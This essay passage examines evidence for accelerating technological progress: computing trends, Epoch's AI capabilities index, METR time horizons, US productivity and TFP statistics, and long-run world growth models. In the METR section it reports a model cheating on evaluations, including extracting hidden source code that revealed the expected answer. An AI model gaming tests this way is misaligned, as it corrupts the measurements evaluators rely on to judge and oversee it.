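The best evidence that some technologies accelerate comes from computing. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) studied six measures: how much data a given volume can store, how fast a cable can carry data, how many calculations a machine can do per second, and a cost-based version of each. Five of the records go back to the nineteenth century. Doubling times shortened in all six, and statistical tests rejected a constant growth rate.

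It is less clear what kind of acceleration this was. Nagy and colleagues fitted three curves to each record: a hyperbola, the double exponential that Kurzweil proposed, and two exponentials joined at a date chosen by computer. Two exponentials would mean a single speedup, while a hyperbola would mean a continuing one. The joined exponentials scored best for five of the six records, and the double exponential did worse than the hyperbola for four, but the differences were too small to establish which curve was best. The three curves nearly coincide over the period with data and diverge greatly afterward. The dates at which the hyperbolas become infinite were far too uncertain to be useful.

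These results don't contradict Farmer and Lafond, who mention in a footnote that Moore's law may hold only for periods of about 50 years or less. Each of the six records also combines several technologies, because it includes only the best performance at each time. The storage record, for example, runs from punch cards through magnetic tape to magnetic and optical disks. If each of these improved at a constant rate but the later ones improved faster, progress in the record would speed up every time a newer technology took the lead. Further acceleration would then depend on someone inventing a kind of storage that improves faster still.

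The data come from a collection published in 2006, so they don't cover the last twenty years. The best-known trend in chips has not accelerated as a hyperbola would. Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years, the pace Bloom and colleagues assumed up to 2014. Clock speeds, which had risen for decades, levelled off in the mid-2000s, and chip makers turned to running more processors side by side. Transistor counts and clock speeds don't directly measure the cost of a calculation, so they don't show whether Nagy and colleagues' curves have kept bending upwards.

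Outside computing, *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) reports a faster-than-exponential trend in small arms that lasted about 800 years, from bows to modern firearms. The trend appears only in a score that combines several properties of the weapons, not in the energy of their projectiles. The score came from a search for a formula that would make the trend regular, and such a search can find regularity even where simpler measures show none.

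### Epoch's capabilities index

AI also has performance curves, but they are only a few years old. Most tests of AI models stop being useful within a few years, or even months, because the best models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem by combining many tests. Its method scores each model's capability and each test's difficulty on the same scale. Researchers can then compare two models that were never given the same test, much as they could use chess ratings to compare players who have never met.

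The research organisation Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Epoch's September 2026 update put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. Progress seems to have sped up once, around 2024, and then continued steadily at the faster pace.

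The zero on the index and the size of a point are conventions, so a model that scores 150 is not 20% more capable than one that scores 125. Percentage changes do make sense for solar panels, whose price is measured in dollars per watt and can meaningfully be said to have halved. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that the index supports only comparisons between models, not claims about a model's absolute capability.

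The 90% figure is right only if a point represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom. If moving from 140 to 150 takes a smaller real advance than moving from 120 to 130, progress may not have sped up at all. If it takes a larger one, the speedup was bigger than 90%. We can't tell which is true from the test scores alone. The choice of zero and the size of a point don't affect the figure, because changing either leaves the ratio between two slopes the same.

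The index may still be good enough to detect a sudden change. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the rate of progress the company would expect without significant help from AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes using Epoch's index to detect such a change, with a baseline from a fixed period. Suppose the yearly gain rises from 10 points to 15, then 22.5, then 34. If a company always compares the latest year with the one before, the gain is never more than about 1.5 times the baseline, even though it has more than tripled since the first year.

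### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures AI progress in a more familiar unit, human working time. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same ones. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the approximate horizons below, and the last column shows the doubling time they imply.

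| Model | Release | Time horizon | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but every 89 days using only data from 2024 onward. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year at the slower rate and about 17-fold at the faster one.

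The shrinking doubling times in the table resemble hyperbolic growth, but the latest one is very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is 5 to 66 hours. At 5 hours, the doubling time since GPT-5 would be about eight months, longer than in any other row, and at 66 hours it would be about six weeks. The range is wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could show its limit. Lee therefore thinks the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

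Cheating made the measurements even less reliable. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. This is about half the doubling time for 2019 to 2025, but longer than the 89-day estimate. The two estimates use different tasks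 and periods, so they don't prove that progress has slowed, but they don't support the idea that doubling times keep shrinking either. As with Epoch's index, the simplest reading is that progress sped up once, around 2024.

Measuring tasks in hours makes it possible to calculate a doubling time, but a task twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard, and success at one kind of work may not carry over to others. Most of METR's original tasks had clear goals and answers that a computer could check. The update also included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single doubling time for "AI capabilities" therefore hides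 large differences between kinds of work, just as a single improvement rate for all technology would.

### Rising spending on AI

Both AI series track the best model available, however much it cost to build, while most of the curves Farmer and Lafond studied track cost per unit. The difference matters because AI companies have been spending more and more on computing power and research. Similarly, a plot of the size of the world's largest solar farm would show rapid growth even if solar panels never got cheaper.

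If doubling spending is enough to double a model's time horizon, companies that double their spending every year will double horizons every year, even if the underlying technology doesn't improve. If they then start doubling their spending every six months, horizons will double every six months too, and the chart will look the same as if researchers had started finding better ideas faster. AI tools that help with the research could produce the same pattern, and neither series is enough to tell these causes apart.

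A better equivalent of falling solar prices would be the fall in the computing power that a model needs to reach a given level of ability. Ho and colleagues estimate how quickly better algorithms reduce this requirement, and their rates are higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. This measure excludes the effect of using more computing power, but not the effect of hiring more researchers.

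Extending the AI trends by date implicitly assumes Moore's law, which works well as long as the effort behind a technology keeps growing at its usual pace. If AI progress depends on cumulative effort, as in Wright's law, it will slow when spending stops growing exponentially and speed up if effort grows even faster. The steady trend since 2024 can't show which law applies to AI, for the same reason that the two laws are hard to tell apart for solar panels.

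## Technological progress in productivity statistics

AI models and chips have improved quickly, but people spend most of their money on things that improve slowly, such as housing, food and care. Productivity statistics cover nearly all of these goods and services together. They compare what businesses produce with the work and equipment they use, so a technology counts only as much as it helps businesses produce. If technology in general were speeding up, productivity should eventually grow faster too. In the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, productivity has grown more slowly than before for most of the time since the early 1970s.

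### Growth accounting

The simplest measure is labour productivity, or output per hour worked. It rises when technology improves, but also when companies buy more machines, hire staff with more experience or get people to work harder. A bakery that buys a second oven of the same model may bake more bread per hour worked without any improvement in technology.

Growth accounting, which the economist Robert Solow made standard in 1957, tries to isolate technology by subtracting the growth of everything else:

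TFP growth = g_Y − (s_K × g_K + s_L × g_L)

- g_Y is the growth of output after inflation.
- g_K and g_L are the growth of capital and labour. An hour of work by an experienced engineer counts for more than an hour by a trainee.
- s_K and s_L are the shares of capital and labour in total costs, which add up to 1. If companies pay for each input roughly according to what it adds to output, these shares show how much output should grow when that input grows by 1%.

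Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is whatever the inputs do not explain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) provides a real example. The bureau, a US government agency also known as the BLS, found that business output outside farming grew by 2.6% in 2025, capital by 2.7% and labour by 1.1%. It put the growth of the two inputs combined at 1.7%, which implies a weight of about 0.38 for capital and 0.62 for labour:

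2.6 − (0.38 × 2.7 + 0.62 × 1.1) = 2.6 − 1.7 = 0.9

The official figure for TFP growth is 0.8%, and the difference is due to rounding. Labour productivity grew by 2.2% in the same year. More capital per hour contributed 0.9 percentage points of this, a more skilled or experienced workforce contributed 0.4, and TFP contributed 0.8.

### Why TFP is not the same as technology

TFP growth includes anything that raises output without raising the measured inputs. The BLS lists new technology as one source, along with greater efficiency, economies of scale and the movement of resources between companies. When workers move from a less productive company to a more productive one, as in the earlier two-firm example, TFP rises without any invention.

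TFP also excludes some technological progress. The BLS counts research and software as capital, so it subtracts much of what companies gain from their own research when it calculates TFP. Similarly, when an American company buys better chips from Taiwan, the improvement counts as additional capital rather than TFP growth, if the statistics are adjusted for the chips' quality.

TFP also varies with how intensively companies use their workers and machines. If a factory owner responds to a boom by running the same machines for a second shift, output per machine rises and so does TFP. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's quarterly series, *Total Factor Productivity*, corrects for changes in how hard people work and how many hours a week machines run. Economists can't observe these directly for the whole economy, so they infer them from changes in hours per worker, assuming that companies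 that ask staff to stay longer are usually also pushing them and their equipment harder. The corrected series is a closer measure of technology than ordinary TFP, but it still includes some effects of competition and of workers moving between industries.

### The American record

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming has grown by 2.1% a year since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It rose by nearly 3% a year until 1973, then about half as fast for two decades. Growth picked up in the mid-1990s as companies bought computers and connected them to the internet, but the surge lasted less than ten years.

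The table combines averages from Li (2026), *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, with averages from the BLS. Li, an economist at the San Francisco Fed, adjusts TFP for how intensively companies use their workers and machines, while the BLS does not.

| Period | Labour productivity, growth per year | TFP, growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% | 2.0% | Li |
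| 2005–2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% | Li |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% | Li |
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 1.3% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.6% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2% | 1.0% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

The surge looks smaller in the BLS figures partly because the bureau averages over whole business cycles, which splits the surge between two rows. Both sources show growth rising and then falling back. Output per hour doubles in 21 years at 3.3% annual growth and in 47 years at 1.5%.

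### Gordon's one-time inventions

Robert Gordon, whose growth figures Cowen and Southwood used, thinks the decades of fast growth were the exception. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and modern chemistry transformed daily life within about a century, and that a society can make such changes only once. He estimates that TFP grew about a third as fast after 1970 as it did between 1920 and 1970. Computers changed communication, entertainment and office work, but they changed food, housing and transport much less, so their effect on growth soon faded.

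The economic historian Joel Mokyr objects that past inventions are a poor guide to future ones, and that science advances when researchers get better tools. Seventeenth-century astronomers needed the telescope, and today's biologists have computers that can search enormous amounts of data. His argument gives a reason to expect new breakthroughs, but no estimate of their size or timing.

Gordon's forecast has been too low so far. He expected output per hour to grow by about 1.2% a year between 2015 and 2040. In American businesses it has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, according to BLS data reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Gordon was forecasting the whole economy, where productivity usually grows a little more slowly than in businesses, but that explains only part of the gap. The TFP figures fit his view better, since growth in Li's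 measure has risen only from 0.5% to 0.7% a year.

### Philippon's constant amounts

The economist Thomas Philippon doubts that there was much of a slowdown to explain. In *Additive Growth* (2022), he used data from 23 countries, going back to 1890, and found that TFP growth was better described as a constant amount per year than as the constant percentage economists usually assume.

If TFP rises by the same amount each year, its percentage growth rate falls. A TFP index that starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year grows by 2% at first but by only 1% after 50 years. An economist who expects a constant percentage will see a long slowdown and look for its cause.

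If Philippon is right, the yearly increase in TFP has neither grown nor shrunk since the middle of the twentieth century. That would also make the rise in research effort more striking, because 23 times as many researchers would be adding the same amount each year.

But American productivity has grown by constant amounts only on average over many decades. If the yearly gain had been constant, percentage growth would have declined gently after 2004, but in Li's figures it dropped to a quarter of its previous rate. Philippon himself finds that the yearly gain in the United States became larger around the early 1930s. Over a few centuries, a series of such increases could look much like exponential growth, or even faster growth.

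His result also depends on whether one measures TFP or output per hour. Better technology makes it worthwhile to buy more equipment, which raises output further. If capital grows as fast as output in the long run, output per hour rises in proportion to TFP raised to the power 1 / (1 − s_K). With the BLS weight of 0.38 for capital, the exponent is about 1.6, so doubling TFP roughly triples output per hour. Adding the same amount to TFP every year therefore adds a larger amount to output per hour each year, although the percentage growth of output per hour still falls.

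Philippon's description implies a different baseline for judging AI's effect on growth. If TFP rises by the same amount each year, its percentage growth rate will keep drifting down, and AI would have to increase the yearly gain just to hold that rate steady. Permanently faster growth would take more than one break, because the rate starts to fall again after each one.

### The years since 2023

Labour productivity has grown one percentage point a year faster since the start of 2023 than it did between 2005 and 2022. Li attributes much of the growth to investment and to companies using their workers and machines more intensively, which together contributed 1.3 points a year, nearly double their earlier contribution. Total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for only about 0.2 points of the speedup.

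The most recent year shows even more clearly how labour productivity can grow while measured technology does not. In the San Francisco Fed's quarterly figures, output per hour rose by about 2.0% in the year to mid-2026:

- About 0.9 points came from more capital per hour and a more skilled workforce.
- The other 1.1 points were ordinary TFP growth.
- But companies also used their workers and machines about 1.5% more intensively. Subtracting this from 1.1 leaves adjusted TFP growth of −0.4%.

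A company can raise output per hour by buying more servers for its staff. If output grows only as much as expected from the extra servers, TFP stays the same. Companies can keep adding capital for a long time, but they can't keep making people work harder or machines run longer, so some of the recent growth in output per hour is likely to be temporary.

Adjusted TFP fell, but the quarterly figures vary too much to show that American companies lost know-how. At annual rates, adjusted TFP grew by 2.35% in the third quarter of 2025 and shrank by 2.19% in the second quarter of 2026. The BLS figure of 0.8% growth for 2025 is consistent with the decline because it covers an earlier period and includes the effect of using capital and labor more intensively.

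The faster growth in output per hour is also hard to attribute to AI. Li found that the industries that adopted AI fastest do not contribute more to overall productivity growth than they did before the pandemic. Professional services, where adoption is high, were an exception and raised their contribution more than any other industry. But information, finance and education also use AI a lot, and their contributions did not grow faster. This is weak evidence against an effect of AI, because other changes in those industries could have hidden it.

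*Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR’s Policy Forum* (Daly, 2026) compares AI with earlier technologies using a ten-year average of labour productivity growth. Daly, who heads the San Francisco Fed, pointed to a large and lasting boost from electrification and a smaller one from the internet. AI enthusiasts had predicted a bigger boost than electrification's, but she said it "doesn't look quite there". However, a ten-year average is slow to show recent changes, and most of the decade it now covers came before ChatGPT.

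### Revisions

The newest labour productivity figures are better. The Tribune reports that labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. The BLS also raised its second-quarter figure from 1.4% to 2.1% because output had grown more than it first estimated. The San Francisco Fed published its TFP figures in August, before this revision. The extra 0.7 points in one quarter's annual rate add about 0.2 points to growth over the whole year, so adjusted TFP might have fallen by 0.2% rather than 0.4% if nothing else changed.

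Revisions can also cancel out. The BLS first put productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 0.8%. It lowered this figure in June, after the estimate of economic growth fell from 2.0% to 1.6%. Quartz (2026) attributes the lower estimate of economic growth to weaker investment and consumer spending. By September the productivity figure was back at 0.8%. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, explains that economists calculate output per hour from separate data on spending, prices and hours, all of which contain errors.

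Hours may currently be the weakest of the three. Fleming (2026), in *Q1 2026*, an analysis for a productivity research group, describes how undercounting immigrants could distort them. Companies usually include unauthorized immigrants in the workforce counts they report to the BLS. But the agency later corrects these counts using unemployment insurance records, which require Social Security numbers and so omit many of these workers. If the correction removes hours that people did work, measured output per hour will be too high. Fleming thinks the effect may have grown in 2024 and 2025.

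Fleming nonetheless sees a revival, estimating that trend growth in labour productivity had reached 2.5% a year by early 2026, the fastest since the surge that ended in 2005. Klein, writing three months later, put growth over the latest year at about 2%, only slightly above the trend between 2004 and 2019. They disagree partly because yearly growth slowed from 2.9% in the first quarter to about 2.2% in the second. Fleming's method also smooths the series, and such methods are least reliable for the most recent quarters, because later data can still change the trend.

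### How long a new trend takes to detect

Economists use regime-switching models to estimate how likely it is that the latest productivity data come from a long period of fast growth. These models assume that productivity alternates between long periods of fast and slow growth, with random ups and downs in each. In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster calculated a 57% chance from labour productivity up to the end of 2025, but only 21% from adjusted TFP. The St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* estimates a 25% chance for early 2026, using another model of this type.

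Abdelrahman and Foerster say that a new period of fast growth usually becomes obvious with hindsight, but they do not say how many years it takes to detect one. They tested their model on the 1990s by giving it only the data up to 1997. The estimated odds of a surge were rising, but the model still did not detect that one had begun. Detection at the time would have been harder, because the test used figures that statisticians had since corrected. Daly (2026), in *The AI Moment?*, recounts that the data published in 1995 and 1996 showed no speedup, although in revised figures it began before 1995. Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, suspected that the official numbers were wrong because companies were investing so heavily in computers and telling him about the results.

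A rough calculation suggests how long it might take to detect a one-point rise in trend TFP growth. If quarterly growth typically differs from its trend by 2 percentage points at an annual rate, and the differences are independent, the average over n quarters has a standard error of 2 / √n points. A one-point rise is twice the standard error when n is 16, which takes four years. If the typical difference is 3 points, it takes nine years. The true wait would be longer because the old trend is also uncertain.

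The same calculation shows that a much larger speedup, of 5 points, would be detectable within about half a year, even with the noisier data. So the statistics can't yet rule out that AI has modestly raised growth since 2023, but they rule out that it has already raised TFP growth several-fold, unless they miss most of what AI produces.

### Quality and free goods

Statisticians may miss progress because they have to separate price changes from quality changes. If a laptop costs 5% more than last year's model but is 20% better, its price has fallen relative to its quality. If statisticians overlook the improvement, they record 5% inflation, and real output looks smaller than it is. Free services are even harder to include. Someone who asks a free chatbot to draft a letter instead of paying a lawyer $200 may be just as well off, but measured output falls by $200.

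These errors surely exist, but they can explain a slowdown only if they have grown. If statisticians understate growth by half a percentage point every year, the gap between fast and slow years stays the same. Official figures also missed much of the benefit of antibiotics, refrigerators and indoor plumbing, which Gordon uses to argue that the earlier period was even better than it looks. David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf tested the explanation in 2016 for computers and related products. They found that the errors were already large before 2004, when the United States made more of this equipment domestically, and that correcting them made the slowdown slightly larger.

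The amount of missing output is also very large. If output per hour had kept growing by 3.3% a year after 2004 instead of 1.5%, it would have been about 37% higher by the end of 2022. Supporters of the mismeasurement explanation would have to find unrecorded benefits worth more than a third of everything American businesses produced that year, beyond what the statistics were already missing in 2004. For AI, they would have to show that the value people get from free or improved services has grown much faster since 2023 than the value of earlier free services, such as search engines and online maps, did before then.

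### The productivity J-curve

The second defence is that companies have to reorganize before they benefit from a new technology, and that statisticians count the cost of this work but not its result. Daly explains the history of electricity this way. Electricity took nearly a century after the discoveries of Michael Faraday and Joseph Henry in the 1830s to boost productivity growth. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Replacing the engine with one big electric motor changed little. The large gains came in the 1920s, when factory owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the flow of work. Daly thinks that banks which use AI to check loan applications, but otherwise handle them as before, are like the factories that had only replaced the engine.

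Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named the resulting pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a company has 100 employees who each make one unit a year. It assigns five of them to redesign the production process, so measured output, which excludes the value of the better process, falls to 95. The next year, all 100 employees make the product, and output rises to 110. Measured productivity falls by 5% and then jumps by 16%, while the real improvement is 10%. On a chart, the dip followed by a steep rise looks like a J.

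Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used companies' stock market values to estimate how much of this hidden investment accompanied computers and software. Including it raised the level of TFP in 2017 to about 16% above the official figure. But stock prices also reflect market power and optimism, so some of that value may not come from better processes.

Hidden investment reduces measured growth only while it is becoming a larger share of output. If the company in the example permanently kept five people on redesign, its measured output would be lower but would grow at the normal rate from then on. Measured growth in adjusted TFP has been 0.7% a year since 2023, compared with 2.0% between 1996 and 2004. For true growth since 2023 to have matched the earlier rate, hidden investment's share of business output would have to have risen by about 1.3 percentage points every year. By mid-2026, companies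 would be putting around 4.5% of output into hidden investment on top of the share they were already spending.

Fleming cites figures from FutureTech that make an increase of this size doubtful, though they only run to 2025. Among the large American companies in the S&P 500, half of the technology firms had built AI deeply into their business processes by then, up from 15% in 2021. Fewer than 6% of the other firms had done so, up from 2%. Another 48% of the firms outside technology had an advanced pilot project, and such projects take up staff time that the statistics don't count as investment.

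The J-curve also predicts that once companies finish reorganizing, measured TFP will grow faster than technology improves, because the hidden investment will start to raise output without being counted as an input. If companies stop expanding that investment and TFP still grows by only 0.5 to 0.7% a year, the unmeasured early gains probably never existed.

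## World economic growth over the long run

Estimates of total world output go back thousands of years, while productivity statistics cover little more than a century. The output estimates provide the strongest historical evidence for acceleration in the strict sense of a rising growth rate. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) puts world output at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019, all in 1990 dollars. On average, output doubled about every 1,300 years before 1820 and every 30 years afterwards. The latest doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

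Roodman, an economist who did this work for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimated the world's output in 10,000 BCE by multiplying an estimated 4 million people by $400 each per year, a bare subsistence income. Most people lived barely above that level until about 1800, so the early output estimates mostly reflect population. The table uses population estimates from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993), and the population roughly doubles from each row to the next.

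| Year | World population (millions) | Years for this doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4000 BCE | 7 | – |
| 3000 BCE | 14 | 1,000 |
| 2000 BCE | 27 | 1,000 |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 1,000 |
| 500 BCE | 100 | 500 |
| 600 CE | 200 | 1,100 |
| 1500 | 425 | 900 |
| 1800 | 900 | 300 |
| 1920 | 1,813 | 120 |
| 1970 | 3,693 | 50 |

The doubling times shrink greatly overall, but not steadily. Population doubled in the 500 years before 500 BCE and then took more than twice as long to double again.

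### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer explained the acceleration as a loop between population and technology:

1. A better farming technique lets the same land produce more food.
2. Population grows until each person has so little land that income falls back to its old level, where births and deaths balance.
3. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, so twice as many people have twice as many ideas.
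4. Any number of people can use an idea without using it up. Technology therefore improves twice as fast for everyone, and the number of people it can feed grows twice as fast too.

If this is right, the growth rate of population should be proportional to population. Kremer tested the prediction with 37 population estimates going back a million years. For every additional billion people, population grew about 0.52 percentage points a year faster, and his fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero people, as the theory requires. If technology had improved at a constant rate, growth would not have risen with population.

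Two things that both increase over time can be correlated without one causing the other, so Kremer also compared societies that had no contact and could not share inventions. Those with more land started out with more people, and their technology and population then grew faster. This comparison is better evidence that people produce ideas, although larger territories may have had other advantages, such as more plants and animals to domesticate.

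### Growth that rises with output

A more general version of Kremer's result is the equation

g = s × y^B

where y is world output, g is its yearly growth rate, s is a constant that sets the pace, and B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If B is 0, then y^B is 1 and output grows at the rate s however large it gets, which is exponential growth. If B is 1, doubling output doubles its growth rate.

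For any B above 0, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so the next doubling takes 1/2^B as long. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 100 years.

| | B = 0 | B = 0.55 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 100 years | 100 years | 100 years |
| Second doubling | 100 years | 68 years | 50 years |
| Third doubling | 100 years | 47 years | 25 years |
| Fourth doubling | 100 years | 32 years | 12.5 years |
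| Time until output is infinite | never | 315 years | 200 years |

If B is above 0, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. The time left until output becomes infinite is 1 / (B × g), where g is the current growth rate. If output is growing at 3.5% a year and B is 0.55, the equation gives infinite output in about 52 years.

In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of this kind to world population. They predicted, presumably as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

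### Roodman's random histories

The technical version of Roodman's study, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), adds random shocks at every moment to account for plagues, wars and lucky inventions, which a smooth curve leaves out. Each shock also affects later growth, so an epidemic that shrinks the economy makes it grow more slowly afterward. Roodman fitted this model to 36 estimates of world output between 10,000 BCE and 2019 and found a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

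He then used the model to simulate alternative histories. In one of twenty simulations, output became infinite by 3000 BCE, while in others it was still finite in 5000 CE. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated paths. In simulations that start from 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. These figures assume that the equation has the right form, which is the main uncertainty.

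Staying near the middle of the simulations is also a weak test, because Roodman fitted the model to the same history. A harder test is to forecast each value using only earlier data. When he used data up to 1700, output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of its forecasts, while all four values since 1990 were low relative to theirs. The nineteenth century was thus a sharper break than the model predicts, and recent growth has been slower than it predicts.

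Roodman does not believe output will become infinite. In his model, innovation is a stream of infinitely small steps that spread around the world instantly, whereas real inventions take time to adopt. He takes the result as a sign of where growth is heading. If the long-run pattern continues, he expects another economic explosion, most plausibly through AI: "It wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big." He also thinks the same instability could lead to collapse. In a version of the model where production uses up natural resources, output takes off and then crashes.

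### Why growth stopped accelerating

Kremer's loop works only if people have more children when output rises. Szostak notes in *Population Movements* that a larger food supply only allows population to grow, and that people still have to decide to have more children. They did so for a long time, and according to Equitable Growth, the growth rate of world population closely followed income per person from the early nineteenth century until roughly the Second World War.

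After that, the relationship no longer held. Women had about five children on average in the early 1950s and about 2.5 by the late 2010s. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Growth in world output peaked at around 5% a year in the 1960s and averaged about 3.5% in the first two decades of this century. In the richest countries, growth in output per person stopped rising earlier, around 1900.

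The fuller version of Kremer's model predicts such a break. Population can grow only so fast, so once technology improves quickly enough, it outpaces population growth and people get richer. Richer parents have fewer children, partly because they give up more in wages to spend time raising them, and partly because they invest more in each child's education.

In Roodman's illustration of his model, output depends on technology and on three inputs that grow through reinvestment (capital, population and skills), each with a weight of 0.3. If all three keep pace with output, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10%, because a bigger economy supports more people, machines and schooling, which make it bigger still. Research spending also rises by 10%, but each 1% improvement in technology makes further progress β% harder, where β is the measure of growing difficulty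 in the idea production function. Growth therefore accelerates as long as β is below 10. Roodman adapted the method of Bloom and colleagues to his model and found a β of about 4 for the United States, so growth can accelerate in this illustration even as ideas get harder to find.

If population stops responding to output, the same 1% improvement raises output by only 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5%. This is too little to offset a β of 4, so growth slows unless something else keeps adding to research effort. In the United States, the share of people and money devoted to research rose for decades, which may be why growth per person held up as well as it did. Roodman still finds the steadiness puzzling, because American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet growth in output per person has stayed steady since 1820, averaging 1.7% a year. He thinks it is hard to rule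 out that this steady growth is a pause of a century or two in a longer acceleration.

### Hanson's growth modes

The long record could also consist of a few periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), where he fitted a combination of three exponentials to world output over two million years.

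| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE |

Hanson explains the jumps by supposing that a new way of growing starts as a small sector inside the old economy. Early farmers multiplied faster than hunters for millennia before there were enough of them to affect the world total. Once farming dominated, the whole economy grew at farming's rate. The data contain at least one such jump. AI Impacts, a research group, found that world output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BCE, whereas every earlier doubling had taken at least 4,000 years.

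His curves fit well, with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for a hyperbola. But his combination of exponentials has eight parameters and a hyperbola has only three, and extra parameters nearly always improve the fit.

In Hanson's model, the slow transition from farming to industry was still under way in 2000. World output was doubling about every 15 years, and the model predicted that the doubling time would keep falling towards 6.3 years. Instead, the next doubling took 19 years. A simpler version, which adds up four exponentials, did better in a test on the twentieth century. Using only data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the actual growth was 37-fold.

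If a fourth mode followed and outpaced industry by a factor similar to those of earlier transitions, output would double every one to three weeks. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a mode within the next century. The forecast extrapolates from only two transitions between economic modes, plus an earlier one from the growth of animal brains to human hunting, so both the occurrence and the size of another jump are little more than guesses.

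### Whether the early data can show acceleration

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that anyone knows enough about the distant past to choose between these models. He calls most data on premodern growth "extremely unreliable". As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all derive from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a review of six population datasets, calls the method behind all of them "educated guess-work". The datasets largely agree, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because their compilers copied and adjusted each other's figures.

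Plausible errors in the population estimates are large enough to turn the apparent acceleration into a slowdown. Kremer's estimates are 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. Population therefore doubled about every 1,850 years before the year 1 and about every 1,130 years between then and 1500, which looks like acceleration. If the population in the year 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million, the doubling times would be about 1,670 and 2,030 years, which means growth slowed down. Roodman's error range for the year 1 is wider than that, at 75% either way.

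To fill gaps in the output figures for years before 1500, Roodman also assumes that income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows average income falling between 1300 and 1400, when the Black Death killed much of Europe's population, although historians think the survivors became richer.

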